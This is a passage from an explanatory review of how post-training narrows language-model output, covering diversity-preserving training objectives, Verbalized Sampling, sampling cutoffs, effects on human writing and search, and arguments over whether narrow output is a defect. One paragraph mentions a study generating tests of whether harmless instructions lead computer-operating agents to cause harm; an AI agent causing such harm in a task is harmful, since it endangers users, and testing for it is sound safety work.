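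average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model) − λ × KL(model's views ‖ target views)

where λ sets the strength of the new penalty. At the optimum, the share of each view is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(β/(β+λ)) × (target share)^(λ/(β+λ))

Suppose the two answers in the 60–40 example express opposing views and the developer wants an even split. With β at 0.1 and λ at 1, the preferred view gets 59% of the answers, compared with 98% under ordinary RLHF. Lowering β to 0.01 raises its share only to 60%, while ordinary RLHF would give the other view almost no probability.

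The new penalty doesn't change the mix of answers that RLHF produces within each view, so a model could express both views in the right proportions but argue each one the same way every time. However, a model can't lower the penalty by paraphrasing, whereas doing so would increase the entropy that Soft Preference Learning rewards.

The practical version is looser than the formula because it matches stance ratings pooled across many prompts. An AI judge rates each answer's stance from 1 to 7. A model can therefore take one side on every question about hierarchy if it takes the other side on enough other questions, and someone who asks the same question ten times may see only one view. Dierking and colleagues consider pooled matching the more natural target, because the overall mix of answers matters more in deployment than variety across repeats of one request.

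The method was tested in two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each run, a reward model gave higher scores to responses on one side of a cultural dimension, and the stance target applied to a different dimension.

| Measure | Hierarchy target | Individualism target |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the rewarded side on the other dimension | 43% → 97% | 82% → 91% |
| KL divergence from the stance target | 0.58 → 0.24 | 1.12 → 0.67 |

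Both models moved toward the target while also learning the rewarded preference. In the individualism run, most of the improvement came from a drop in neutral answers from 24% to 14%, against a target of zero. The reward also pushed many of the same answers toward one side, so the two goals partly conflicted. Dierking and colleagues compared the final models with the starting ones, but not with models trained on the same reward without a stance target, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the method.

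The developer has to choose the target, because the mathematics does not determine it. Giving every view an equal share would overrepresent views that few people hold, while shares based on a survey would depend on who was surveyed. Dierking and colleagues leave this choice to future work, along with the question of whether the method preserves steerability.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares the objectives on the 60–40 example, assuming that β is 0.1 and that the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

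| Objective | Preferred answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF or DPO | 98% | 2% |
| Forward KL penalty | 89% | 11% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| Stance-distribution matching, even target, λ = 1 | 59% | 41% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 | 60% | 40% |

The methods can't be ranked by their experimental results because each was tested with different measures of diversity. DivPO was evaluated by counting distinct words and attributes, Soft Preference Learning by using embeddings and AI judges, and inverse probability scaling by counting known solutions. DivPO's 74.6% gain in distinct words therefore can't be compared with gains on the other measures.

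Soft Preference Learning has the best evidence of an advantage over a higher temperature, because its evaluation included the competing DPO model at higher temperatures. Sinha and colleagues compared their method with other training algorithms, but not with GRPO at a higher temperature. A higher temperature might recover some of the missing puzzle solutions, though probably not those that GRPO has made extremely rare.

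All these results come from the researchers who proposed the methods. Tests by other teams could show smaller gains. This happened with the image method DiverseGRPO, which recovered only about a fifth of the lost diversity in a rival team's experiments. Meta employees worked on DivPO and Darling, but that doesn't show Meta uses either method in its released models.

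## Prompting and sampling methods that recover diversity

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt and sometimes the sampling settings. These changes also help test whether post-training erases a model's other answers or only hides them, because an answer that returns without any change to the weights was not erased.

### Temperature and truncation

Raising the temperature can make bad tokens more likely as well as good ones. If a model gives one token 99% of the probability, nine sensible alternatives 0.1% each, and 10,000 nonsense tokens the remaining 0.1% between them, a slightly higher temperature makes both the alternatives and the nonsense more likely.

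| Temperature | Favorite | Nine alternatives | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 76% | 7% | 17% |
| 2 | 22% | 6% | 71% |

The alternatives total no more than about 8% at any temperature. Janus saw the same pattern in text-davinci-002, which went almost directly from its template to incoherent text as the temperature rose.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, top-p keeps enough of them to reach a set share of the probability, and min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. By themselves, these rules can only remove options. In the example, a top-p of 0.9 at a temperature of 1 leaves only the most likely token. But truncation makes higher temperatures usable. At a temperature of 5, a min-p of 0.1 would remove all the nonsense and leave the nine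 alternatives with 69% of the probability.

This works only because every sensible token in the example ranks above every nonsense one. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested whether real models rank tokens this way. They added each candidate token to a partial answer, let the model finish by always taking its most likely next token, and had another model judge the result. Valid tokens were mixed with invalid ones far down the ranking. In a story by Qwen3.5-35B, they checked the 80,000 most likely tokens and still found valid ones far down the list. Larger models ranked tokens only slightly better.

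Any cutoff therefore loses valid tokens or admits invalid ones, and the losses multiply over a long answer. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 1% of the valid texts remain possible. That can still be a huge number, so a reader might not notice the loss.

To measure how much variety the cutoffs miss, Banayeeanzade and colleagues restricted the first two sampling steps to tokens judged valid, then let the model continue normally. This gave an embedding-based diversity score of 0.40. Among settings that kept at least 80% of answers valid, the best scores were 0.33 with top-k, 0.29 with min-p and 0.25 with top-p. The scores varied widely between tests, so the lead over top-k is uncertain. The method is impractical for everyday use because it requires judging a completed answer for every candidate token.

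Sometimes a model ranks valid tokens above invalid ones, and only the sampling cutoff limits diversity. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, sampling with a cutoff set to the exact number of valid tokens at each step could produce every state equally often without errors. Ordinary cutoffs didn't achieve this because they only approximate where the valid tokens end. Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open how much of the problem comes from post-training and how much from pretraining.

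### Lists, follow-ups and varied prompts

A simpler approach is to request several answers in one reply. The earlier answers are then in the model's context, so it can avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate requests. West and Potts saw this effect when they asked for ten random numbers at once.

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 open models to list as many valid answers as possible, up to 50 per question. On 23 questions with a fixed set of answers, such as naming a country in North America, the best model found 96.9% of the answers on average. Picking a model at random for each question still gave 92.7%.

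Real users' open-ended requests were much harder. Each model's score was the total quality of its distinct answers, as a percentage of the highest possible total for 50 answers. The best single model scored 23.8%. Different models did best on different requests, so choosing the best one for each request would have scored 33.0%. A program trained to predict which model to use scored 26.3%.

Users can also ask for "another" answer in the same conversation. Zhang and colleagues compared these follow-ups with separate requests and with lists of 20 answers. They used 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each and collected 100 responses per question from each of eight models. Separate requests covered 10% of the correct answers, follow-ups 51% and lists 64%. Follow-ups were less reliable than lists, covering only 20% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

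A user can instead add variety by changing the context, persona or language of the request. *Forty Shades of Blue* lists multilingual prompting and String Seed of Thought, which uses random strings to create variation, among such methods. Personas help only to the extent that the model can be steered to adopt them.

### Verbalized Sampling

Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their theory of typicality bias, extends a list prompt by also asking for the probability of each answer, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The user can keep all five jokes or have software draw one according to the stated probabilities.

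Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's most likely reply depends on the kind of request. They imagine a completely collapsed model, which always gives its most likely reply to a prompt. If asked for one joke, it always tells the same one. If asked for five, it always gives the same list, but picking from that list at random gives each joke a 20% chance. If asked for jokes with probabilities, it gives a weighted list. Suppose the base model would tell three jokes 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Picking at random from a plain list of the three would make them equally likely, while sampling from a weighted list could reproduce the original percentages.

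The proof shows only that a weighted list can reproduce the base model's distribution if the list includes every possible answer and the model outputs the base model's probabilities correctly. Asking for probabilities doesn't guarantee either condition. For example, a list of five jokes can't include every possible joke.

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes. They tested nine or ten models per task, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each method produced 30 answers per prompt, and the list methods produced them five at a time. The table shows the mean embedding distance, multiplied by 100.

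| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Asking for "another" | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Plain list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Verbalized Sampling after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

The paper's main result is that Verbalized Sampling increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over separate requests. But asking for a plain list achieved 66% of that gain for poems, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. For two of the nine models tested on poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, the plain list did slightly better than basic Verbalized Sampling.

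Human ratings were more favorable to Verbalized Sampling. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories averaged 2.74 with separate requests, 2.76 with a list and 3.06 with Verbalized Sampling. For jokes, the list accounted for nearly all the improvement, as scores rose from 1.83 with separate requests to 2.93 with a list and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. These ratings cover only one model per task and 30 pairs per method.

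Quality usually fell only slightly. With basic Verbalized Sampling, an AI judge's average scores dropped by about one to three points, from between 59 and 84. Scores for weaker models sometimes fell further, and GPT-4.1-mini's story score fell from 50.1 to 43.4. When models reasoned before answering, the average score for poems was higher than with separate requests. Accuracy on factual questions and refusals of harmful requests barely changed. Longer lists produced more variety but lower quality, and generating several answers takes more time and computation than generating one.

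Zhang and colleagues also report that stronger models benefit 1.5 to 2 times as much as weaker ones. Their detailed results support this for poems but not for the other two tasks. The table shows the gain from basic Verbalized Sampling over separate requests.

| Model | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.6 | 10.2 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 12.4 | 37.6 |
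| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.8 | 11.2 | 36.8 |

The smaller model in each pair gained slightly more on stories and jokes. On poems, the larger models gained more on average, but only because of Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models reasoned first, both larger models gained about twice as much as the smaller ones on poems, but not on stories.

The paper's claim to recover 66.8% of the base model's diversity comes from one model family, Tulu 3, in its 70-billion-parameter version. The base model had a diversity score of 22.5. After DPO, the model scored 5.3 with separate requests and about 15 with Verbalized Sampling. The 66.8% is the Verbalized Sampling score as a share of the base model's score. Separate requests already reached about 24% of the base score, so the new prompt recovered a little over half of the diversity that had been lost.

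### What the stated probabilities mean

The probabilities a model states don't match how often it gives each answer to an ordinary request. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state, it answered "California" 95 times out of 100. The probabilities it stated for the 50 states were much more even.

Zhang and colleagues instead compared these probabilities with frequencies in RedPajama, a large web-text dataset. The KL divergence from the web frequencies was 0.14 for GPT-4.1 and 0.15 for Claude 4 Sonnet, compared with 0.44 for a list that weights every state equally. The stated probabilities therefore contain some information about which answers are common. But a model could have learned that people write about California more than Wyoming without having access to the base model's probabilities. The researchers describe the test as a proof of concept on a toy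 question.

The stated probabilities themselves can't explain the gains in creative writing, because the diversity scores counted every answer equally. In another experiment, models played people deciding how much to donate to a charity. Choosing each reply at random from the model's list matched the real distribution of donations better than choosing by stated probability. The largest gap between the simulated and real cumulative distributions averaged 0.198 with random choice, 0.246 with stated probabilities and 0.390 with ordinary prompting. The comparison between the first two isn't clean, because the model decided how many replies to list for random choice, while the researchers fixed the number for stated probabilities.

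Asking a model for probabilities may increase diversity by signaling that unusual answers are welcome, even if the model estimates the probabilities incorrectly. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for answers with probabilities below a threshold, lowering the threshold increased diversity.

### Independent tests

In tests by other teams, the benefit of asking for several answers is clearer than the benefit of asking for probabilities. Liu and colleagues judged Verbalized Sampling similar to or worse than a plain request to list all answers, although their results were mixed when the two prompts had matching wording.

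*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) used Verbalized Sampling over several turns to devise tests of whether harmless instructions can lead computer-operating agents to cause harm. The test ideas were more varied than those from single-shot generation, and stronger models gained more. However, the method differed from single-shot generation both in using several turns and in asking for probabilities, so either could have produced the improvement.

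The added variety may also be superficial. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, write math problems and comments on student essays. They compared these with 1,477 problems from a published curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 teachers. One set of prompts used Verbalized Sampling with 20 answers per request, and another asked for 20 answers reflecting different instructional values.

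Tan and colleagues removed unacceptable answers and also measured similarity after masking details such as names and numbers, since changing these doesn't make a new kind of problem. They then classified each item by what the student had to do, such as compute a value, explain a mistake or connect two ideas. The diversity prompts mostly varied surface features and did not broaden the range of tasks. A higher embedding distance, the main measure in the creative-writing tests, therefore doesn't guarantee that a user gets more kinds of answers.

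### Erased or hidden

Someone with access to the base model can use it to restore variety. Banayeeanzade and colleagues cite methods by Wang and colleagues and by Peeperkorn and colleagues that combine a base model with its aligned version during decoding. The simplest version averages the two models' token probabilities. If the aligned model gives two tokens probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the base model gives them 60% and 40%, the averages are about 80% and 20%. Averaging also brings in the base model's mistakes, and users of most commercial models can't get the base model's probabilities.

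*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) instead copies some of the base model's layers back into the finished model. In three model families, this gave more varied answers to open-ended questions while keeping most of them correct, and combining it with Verbalized Sampling increased variety further. Restoring the same number of the earliest or latest layers worked less well.

Methods that draw on the base model can recover lost variety, but they don't show that the aligned model retained it, because the base model supplies the missing part. Prompting is better evidence of retention because it leaves the weights unchanged. The near-complete lists of countries and similar answers show that models can retain many answers they rarely give.

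This is consistent with the Olmo 3 experiment that Karouzos and colleagues cite to claim that inference-time changes alone aren't enough. They removed the reasoning step but still asked for one answer at a time, and didn't test lists or Verbalized Sampling.

It is less clear how much diversity post-training erases in stories and poems. With Verbalized Sampling, Tulu 3 had about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, but another prompt might recover the rest. Even the two-thirds may not all be recovered diversity, because embedding distance measures how much answers differ, not whether the base model would have given them. A model asked for five different stories could make them differ in new ways while still leaving out some of the base model's ideas.

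## Effects on writing, idea generation, synthetic data and search

Repetitive output matters most when many people take ideas from the same model, or when a program needs many different candidates from it. Most experiments on people compare those who use an assistant with those who don't, so they measure the overall effect of AI help. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers also have to give some people a base model, and only one of the experiments below did.

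### Essays written with a base model and an aligned model

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short opinion essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model davinci and one with text-davinci-003, the RLHF model. Pressing Tab brought up five continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore.

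Writers relied on the two models about equally. They accepted roughly 70% of the suggestions from each, and each model contributed about a third of the text. To compare content, Padmakumar and He had GPT-3.5 summarize every essay as a list of key points, then grouped points with similar wording.

| Measure | Alone | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
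| Distinct key points, as a share of all key points | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all such phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with text-davinci-003 were significantly more alike than those written with davinci or without a model, while davinci made no significant difference. The five suggestions from text-davinci-003 also overlapped more with each other (0.20, compared with 0.11 for davinci). The passages people wrote themselves were no more repetitive than usual, so the loss of diversity came mainly from the model's text.

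This is the most direct evidence that post-training can make people's writing more alike, but the two models also differed in pretraining, because text-davinci-003 came from a newer base model than davinci. The effect was also small, with overlap between key points only 8% higher than when people wrote alone. Each essay's score is its average similarity to the other nine on its topic, so the scores aren't independent and the tests may overstate the statistical significance of the results.

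### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

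Access to five ideas raised average ratings of novelty by 8.1% and usefulness, which included whether the story could become a published book, by 9.0%. Most of the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a word-association test of creativity.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared the embedding of each story with the average for the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers had access to one GPT-4 idea and by 0.72 when they had access to five. These increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among stories written without help. The assisted stories were about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers stayed close to their starting points. Ideas from a single human author might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not test those or ideas from a base model.

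Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, compared brainstorming with ChatGPT to brainstorming with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with suggestions such as "Turn it upside down". The analysis covered 33 people who used both. One task was to think of ways to make a stuffed toy more fun to play with.

People's ideas were 0.47 standard deviations closer to the group's average idea when they used ChatGPT, though the evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.038). Each person's own ideas were about as varied with either tool, and people produced about 15% more ideas with ChatGPT. Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gave similar ideas to different users rather than narrowing each person's thinking.

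When people used ChatGPT, they had slightly fewer ideas that nobody else thought of, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The cards never supply a finished idea, so part of the effect may come from how easily people can copy ChatGPT's suggestions. Since everyone used the aligned model, the experiment can't show whether a base model would have had a smaller effect.

### How large the effect is

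Two reviews of such experiments both found that AI help makes people's work more alike, but their estimates differ widely. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that people with AI help scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity, while the diversity of their ideas was 0.86 standard deviations lower. The diversity estimate comes from only six comparisons in four studies, and leaving out one outlier shrinks the drop to 0.66.

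De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*. The conference paper on this review, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations toward greater similarity. If similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random AI-assisted piece would be more typical than a random unassisted one about 59% of the time. The estimate from Holzner and colleagues implies 73%. The smaller estimate is more credible because it is based on many more studies.

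De Rooij and Biskjaer found a stronger effect when people had to solve a defined problem than when they listed unusual uses for an object. Their review also found a small loss of variety in essays and artworks published after AI tools became common, according to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026). Other changes over the same period could have contributed.

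Seeing AI ideas can make a group's own ideas more diverse. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which more than 800 people saw ideas from ChatGPT, from earlier participants or from both, and then each wrote one new idea. Heavy exposure to ChatGPT's ideas increased the group's diversity but didn't make individual ideas more creative. The comparison group saw other people's ideas instead of working alone, and those examples can also influence what people write. A model's ideas can therefore add variety when people are already copying one another.

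### After people stop using the tool

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 college students who did creative tasks every day for a week. About half used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6. Everyone worked without it on days 1 and 7 and in a follow-up on day 30. The ChatGPT group did better while it had the tool, but lost most of its advantage by day 7.

The ChatGPT group's answers remained more alike, however. On day 1, the average similarity between answers was 0.35 in the ChatGPT group and 0.36 in the other. On day 30, it was 0.39 and 0.33. Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 or less for the day 30 difference. The 31 people in the ChatGPT group form 465 pairs, so that p-value is too small if the test treated every pair as independent. For novelty on day 30, the paper's text reports no significant difference between the groups, but a table shows one.

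Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, ran two larger experiments with 1,100 participants in total. In one, people thought of creative uses for three everyday objects. Some saw seven uses suggested by GPT-4o, others saw seven general strategies for finding uses, and a control group saw neither. After a minute playing the video game Snake, everyone thought of uses for a new object without help.

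People who had earlier help from a model were no more original or productive in the final round, and in some cases their ideas were less original and less varied. Kumar and colleagues attribute the lasting similarity to the strategies people were given. A human teacher who taught everyone the same method might produce the same result, so this isn't clear evidence that a model's narrow output causes harm.

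De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the effect continues after people stop using AI, but Dolan notes that this part of their review relies on few studies. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues tested a base model.

### How quickly new ideas run out

One person who needs many ideas can run into the same problem. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, one of the studies that Holzner and colleagues reviewed, Si and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 research ideas per topic. Only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates. The number of distinct ideas may be higher, because they identified duplicates with embeddings, which can mistake different ideas on one topic for the same idea. They didn't test a base model, which might also have repeated itself.

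The number of different ideas a user gets depends on both how many ideas the model can produce and how evenly it spreads probability across them. For example, two models might be able to produce the same 200 ideas, but one gives every idea equal probability, while the other gives 90% of the probability to ten ideas and divides the rest equally among the other 190.

| Requests | Different ideas, even model | Different ideas, model with favorites |
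|---|---|---|
| 200 | 127 | 29 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 177 |

When a model favors some ideas without losing any, a user can still find them all but has to make far more requests. This extra work is easy to miss in a test that draws only a few answers, and it grows quickly when someone has to read and sort the duplicates by hand.

A web search can offer more variety than a language model because its results come from many authors. Wright and colleagues found that language models produce less diverse output than a basic web search, according to Karouzos and colleagues. People may therefore lose variety when they replace search with a chatbot, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that loss comes from post-training.

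### Training on a narrow model's output

When developers use a repetitive model to write training data, a student model that imitates it perfectly becomes just as repetitive. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* expresses variety as an effective number of choices, which is 1 divided by the chance that two answers match.

Suppose a teacher model gives one answer 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each. The probability that two of its answers match is 0.9² + 10 × 0.01² = 0.811, so it has only about 1/0.811 ≈ 1.2 effective choices, despite having eleven possible answers. Training a student model on more of the teacher's examples would bring the student closer to 1.2, not to the variety of human writing. In a sample of only 100 examples, each rare answer has a 37% chance of not appearing. Over several generations of models, such losses can add up to model collapse.

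The clearest evidence from real models comes from Olmo 3. Think's SFT checkpoint had learned from two teachers, and retraining it on data from more sources recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. This suggests that broader data can restore diversity, though the new data also differed in other ways.

Narrow data can still make a model much more accurate, as it did for Think on GSM8K's math problems. Training on a single teacher's solutions can also increase the number of problems a model can solve in many attempts. Yue and colleagues found this in a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The teacher's knowledge can therefore matter more than the variety of its answers.

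These comparisons don't show how much a student model would gain from more varied examples of the same quality, because the content of the data changed along with its variety. Aligned models' text can also enter training data indirectly, through articles and essays that people write with AI help. Padmakumar and He warn that future models could learn the repetition from such text and spread it.

### Searching with repeated samples

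A program can solve a hard problem by drawing many answers and keeping one that passes a test. This works well only if the attempts fail for different reasons. Suppose a model can use five methods, and exactly one will solve a given problem. Each method is equally likely to be the right one, and the model can't identify it. The table compares three ways of choosing a method for each attempt.

| How often the model uses each method | Success in one attempt | Success in ten attempts | Correlation between attempts |
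|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for each | 20% | 89% | 0 |
| 80% for a favorite, 5% for each other | 20% | 52% | 0.56 |
| 96% for a favorite, 1% for each other | 20% | 28% | 0.90 |

In the middle row, the favorite is the right method for a fifth of problems, and ten attempts almost always include it. For the other four-fifths, each attempt has a 5% chance of using the right method, so ten attempts have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, chance of including it. Across all problems, the chance is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 40% = 52%.

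All three models score the same when researchers grade one answer per problem. But ten attempts from the middle model are worth only about 3.3 independent attempts, and ten from the last are worth about 1.5. This assumes that the most-used method works no more often than the others. If it worked more often, using it more would raise the success rate of a single attempt.

Low diversity also does little harm when the first answer is usually right. By the Vendi score, 16 answers to a GSM8K problem from Olmo 3's finished models counted as about 1.3 different answers. Yet Karouzos and colleagues found that every model they tested, including the base model, solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Think was right 93% of the time on its first attempt, so extra samples could solve few additional problems. Low diversity does more harm on harder problems, where base models can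 overtake models trained with RLVR if both get enough attempts.

**Majority voting** works without a way to check answers, but it relies on varied mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly over six wrong answers, each gets 10%, and the right answer wins when enough answers are sampled. If every mistake is the same wrong answer, that answer gets 60% and wins.

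**Evolutionary search** uses a model to improve a group of candidates, such as computer programs, over many rounds. In each round, software tests the candidates, keeps the best and prompts the model to change or combine them. Variety matters because the best solution may combine features from very different candidates.

For example, suppose a good program needs features A and B, and each first-round candidate has only one of them. If the model picks A and B equally often, a group of ten candidates includes both features 99.8% of the time. If it picks A 95% of the time, the group includes both only 40% of the time, and in most other cases the search has no candidate with B to combine with the A candidates. Running several separate groups improves the odds but takes more computation, and the groups will still resemble one another if the same model generates them all.

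## Whether narrow output is a defect, and what it means for safety

Losing variety does no harm if the missing answers were wrong or unhelpful, but it is a defect if they were as good as the answers that remain and somebody needed them. Researchers disagree about how often that happens, partly because they have tested different kinds of requests.

### The case for narrow answers

Paul Christiano defended narrow output in a comment on *Mysteries of mode collapse*. He wrote that if a user asks whether something is true and the model is 80% sure it is, the intended behavior is to say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in 80% of replies and "no" in the other 20%.

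Suppose a model is 80% confident that the answer to a question is "yes", and that answers given this confidence are right 80% of the time. If the model samples "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, it will be right only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Always answering "yes" raises that to 80% but hides the uncertainty, which the model could convey by always answering "probably" instead.

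Christiano doubted that text-davinci-002 was competent enough to do this and expected it to say "yes" every time. OpenAI later reported that post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated, which fits his doubt. He listed cases in which people do want variety, such as choosing a favorite from several drafts or taking a majority vote, and thought OpenAI should offer both kinds of model. His argument also doesn't apply to a request for a random number, because the model has no uncertain belief to summarize.

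In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) offer a different defense, arguing that an aligned model's longer reply often contains information that a base model spreads over several replies. They tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 broader requests for information or advice. The table shows results for the controversial questions. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, and word overlap is the average share of word stems that two answers to the same question have in common.

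| Model | Helpfulness | Word overlap | Length compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Llama 2 base with example answers in the prompt | 4.00 | 0.23 | 5.5 times |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 11 times |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.37 | 0.45 | 2.6 times |

Lake and colleagues drew five base-model answers to each of the broader requests to see what the chat model had left out. GPT-4 rated how fully the chat model's reply covered each one. The answers with the most information missing from the chat model's reply tended to be unhelpful, while the reply usually covered the helpful ones. On the controversial questions, the base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", and the chat model gave both sides much more often.

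These results make it plausible that Llama 2 Chat lost little useful information on questions of fact and advice. They are weaker evidence about other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were less than a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's and overlapped even more, which means that long, comprehensive replies can't be the only reason for similar answers. GPT-4 also judged both helpfulness and coverage, so if it underrates unconventional answers, losing them would look harmless in these results.

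Giving both sides isn't always an improvement, because some questions have a plain answer. Whether bugs are real is one of them, but text-davinci-002 replied that there was no one answer.

### Where good answers go missing

A long reply can list four arguments, but a single story can't have four alternative plots. Lake and colleagues left out most writing and rewriting requests, so their defense doesn't extend to creative work. It also can't explain the repetition in Parikh's one-word census, because a one-word answer can't include alternatives.

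The Olmo 3 experiments support both sides of the dispute. Post-training mostly removed failing programs on one coding test but mostly removed acceptable answers on a test of following instructions. On conversations about contested values, the answers became much more alike in meaning, but that can't show whether any views were lost, because answers also become alike when each one presents both sides. Surveys with fixed options are better evidence because the model has to choose. Santurkar and colleagues found that models' answers to opinion polls differed substantially from the public's.

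Whether the loss matters can also depend on who is affected. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, ideas from GPT-4 improved individual stories but made them more like one another. This benefits someone who reads one story but not an editor looking for variety. Christiano noted that training has trouble with this because a reward model scores one answer at a time, while people's preferences also depend on what other copies of the model are producing. He thought the usual method might need orders of magnitude more ratings to learn a reasonable way of randomizing.

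### Tasks that need one answer and tasks that need many

In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should decide what ought to vary before measuring diversity. They divide requests into eight types.

| Type of task | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
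| Several correct answers | Name a Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with one solution | Find how many divisors 196 has | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Factual overview | Explain why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Plot, tone, genre and similar elements |
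| Advice or opinion | Suggest a Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

They checked these definitions with 22 people, who judged whether pairs of GPT-4o answers were meaningfully different. Half received the definition for the type of task and half used their own judgment. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90. AI judges that used the definitions had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the people who didn't, compared with 0.78 for embeddings and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier.

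The study covered only 105 pairs and left out math problems because the annotators lacked the expertise. Many of the answers came from prompts that asked for the same differences the definitions describe, which probably helped the AI judges. Still, the results suggest that people have a fairly consistent idea of what counts as a different answer.

Models are less consistent at recognizing the type of task. The commercial models classified about 85% of requests correctly, and two small open models about 50%. Misclassifying a request matters because instructions to be diverse can damage factual answers. On questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for variety produced about two different answers in five attempts, so at least one was wrong. When the prompt specified what should vary, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet consistently gave one answer.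 On math problems, specifying what should vary produced two or three different methods, but general requests for variety did not.

The table doesn't resolve every case. Someone who asks for a Spanish-speaking country may be happy to get Mexico every time, even though other answers are also correct. For a disputed historical event, a developer still has to decide which perspectives are credible enough to include.

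In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues also found that useful variety did not necessarily collapse during alignment, even though earlier research found that token entropy fell. This is another reason not to treat low entropy as a defect in itself.

### The quality–diversity frontier

Researchers often say that models lose variety in exchange for better answers. They can test this by plotting each model's quality against its diversity across many temperatures and prompts. A result is on the frontier if no other result improves on one measure without doing worse on the other. Moving along the frontier trades diversity for quality, or the reverse. If a result is inside the frontier, another setting can improve its quality or diversity without reducing the other.

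These invented scores show why one setting per model isn't enough:

| Model | Temperature | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 60 | 50 |
| Before training | 0.7 | 70 | 35 |
| After training | 1.0 | 70 | 25 |
| After training | 1.3 | 60 | 40 |

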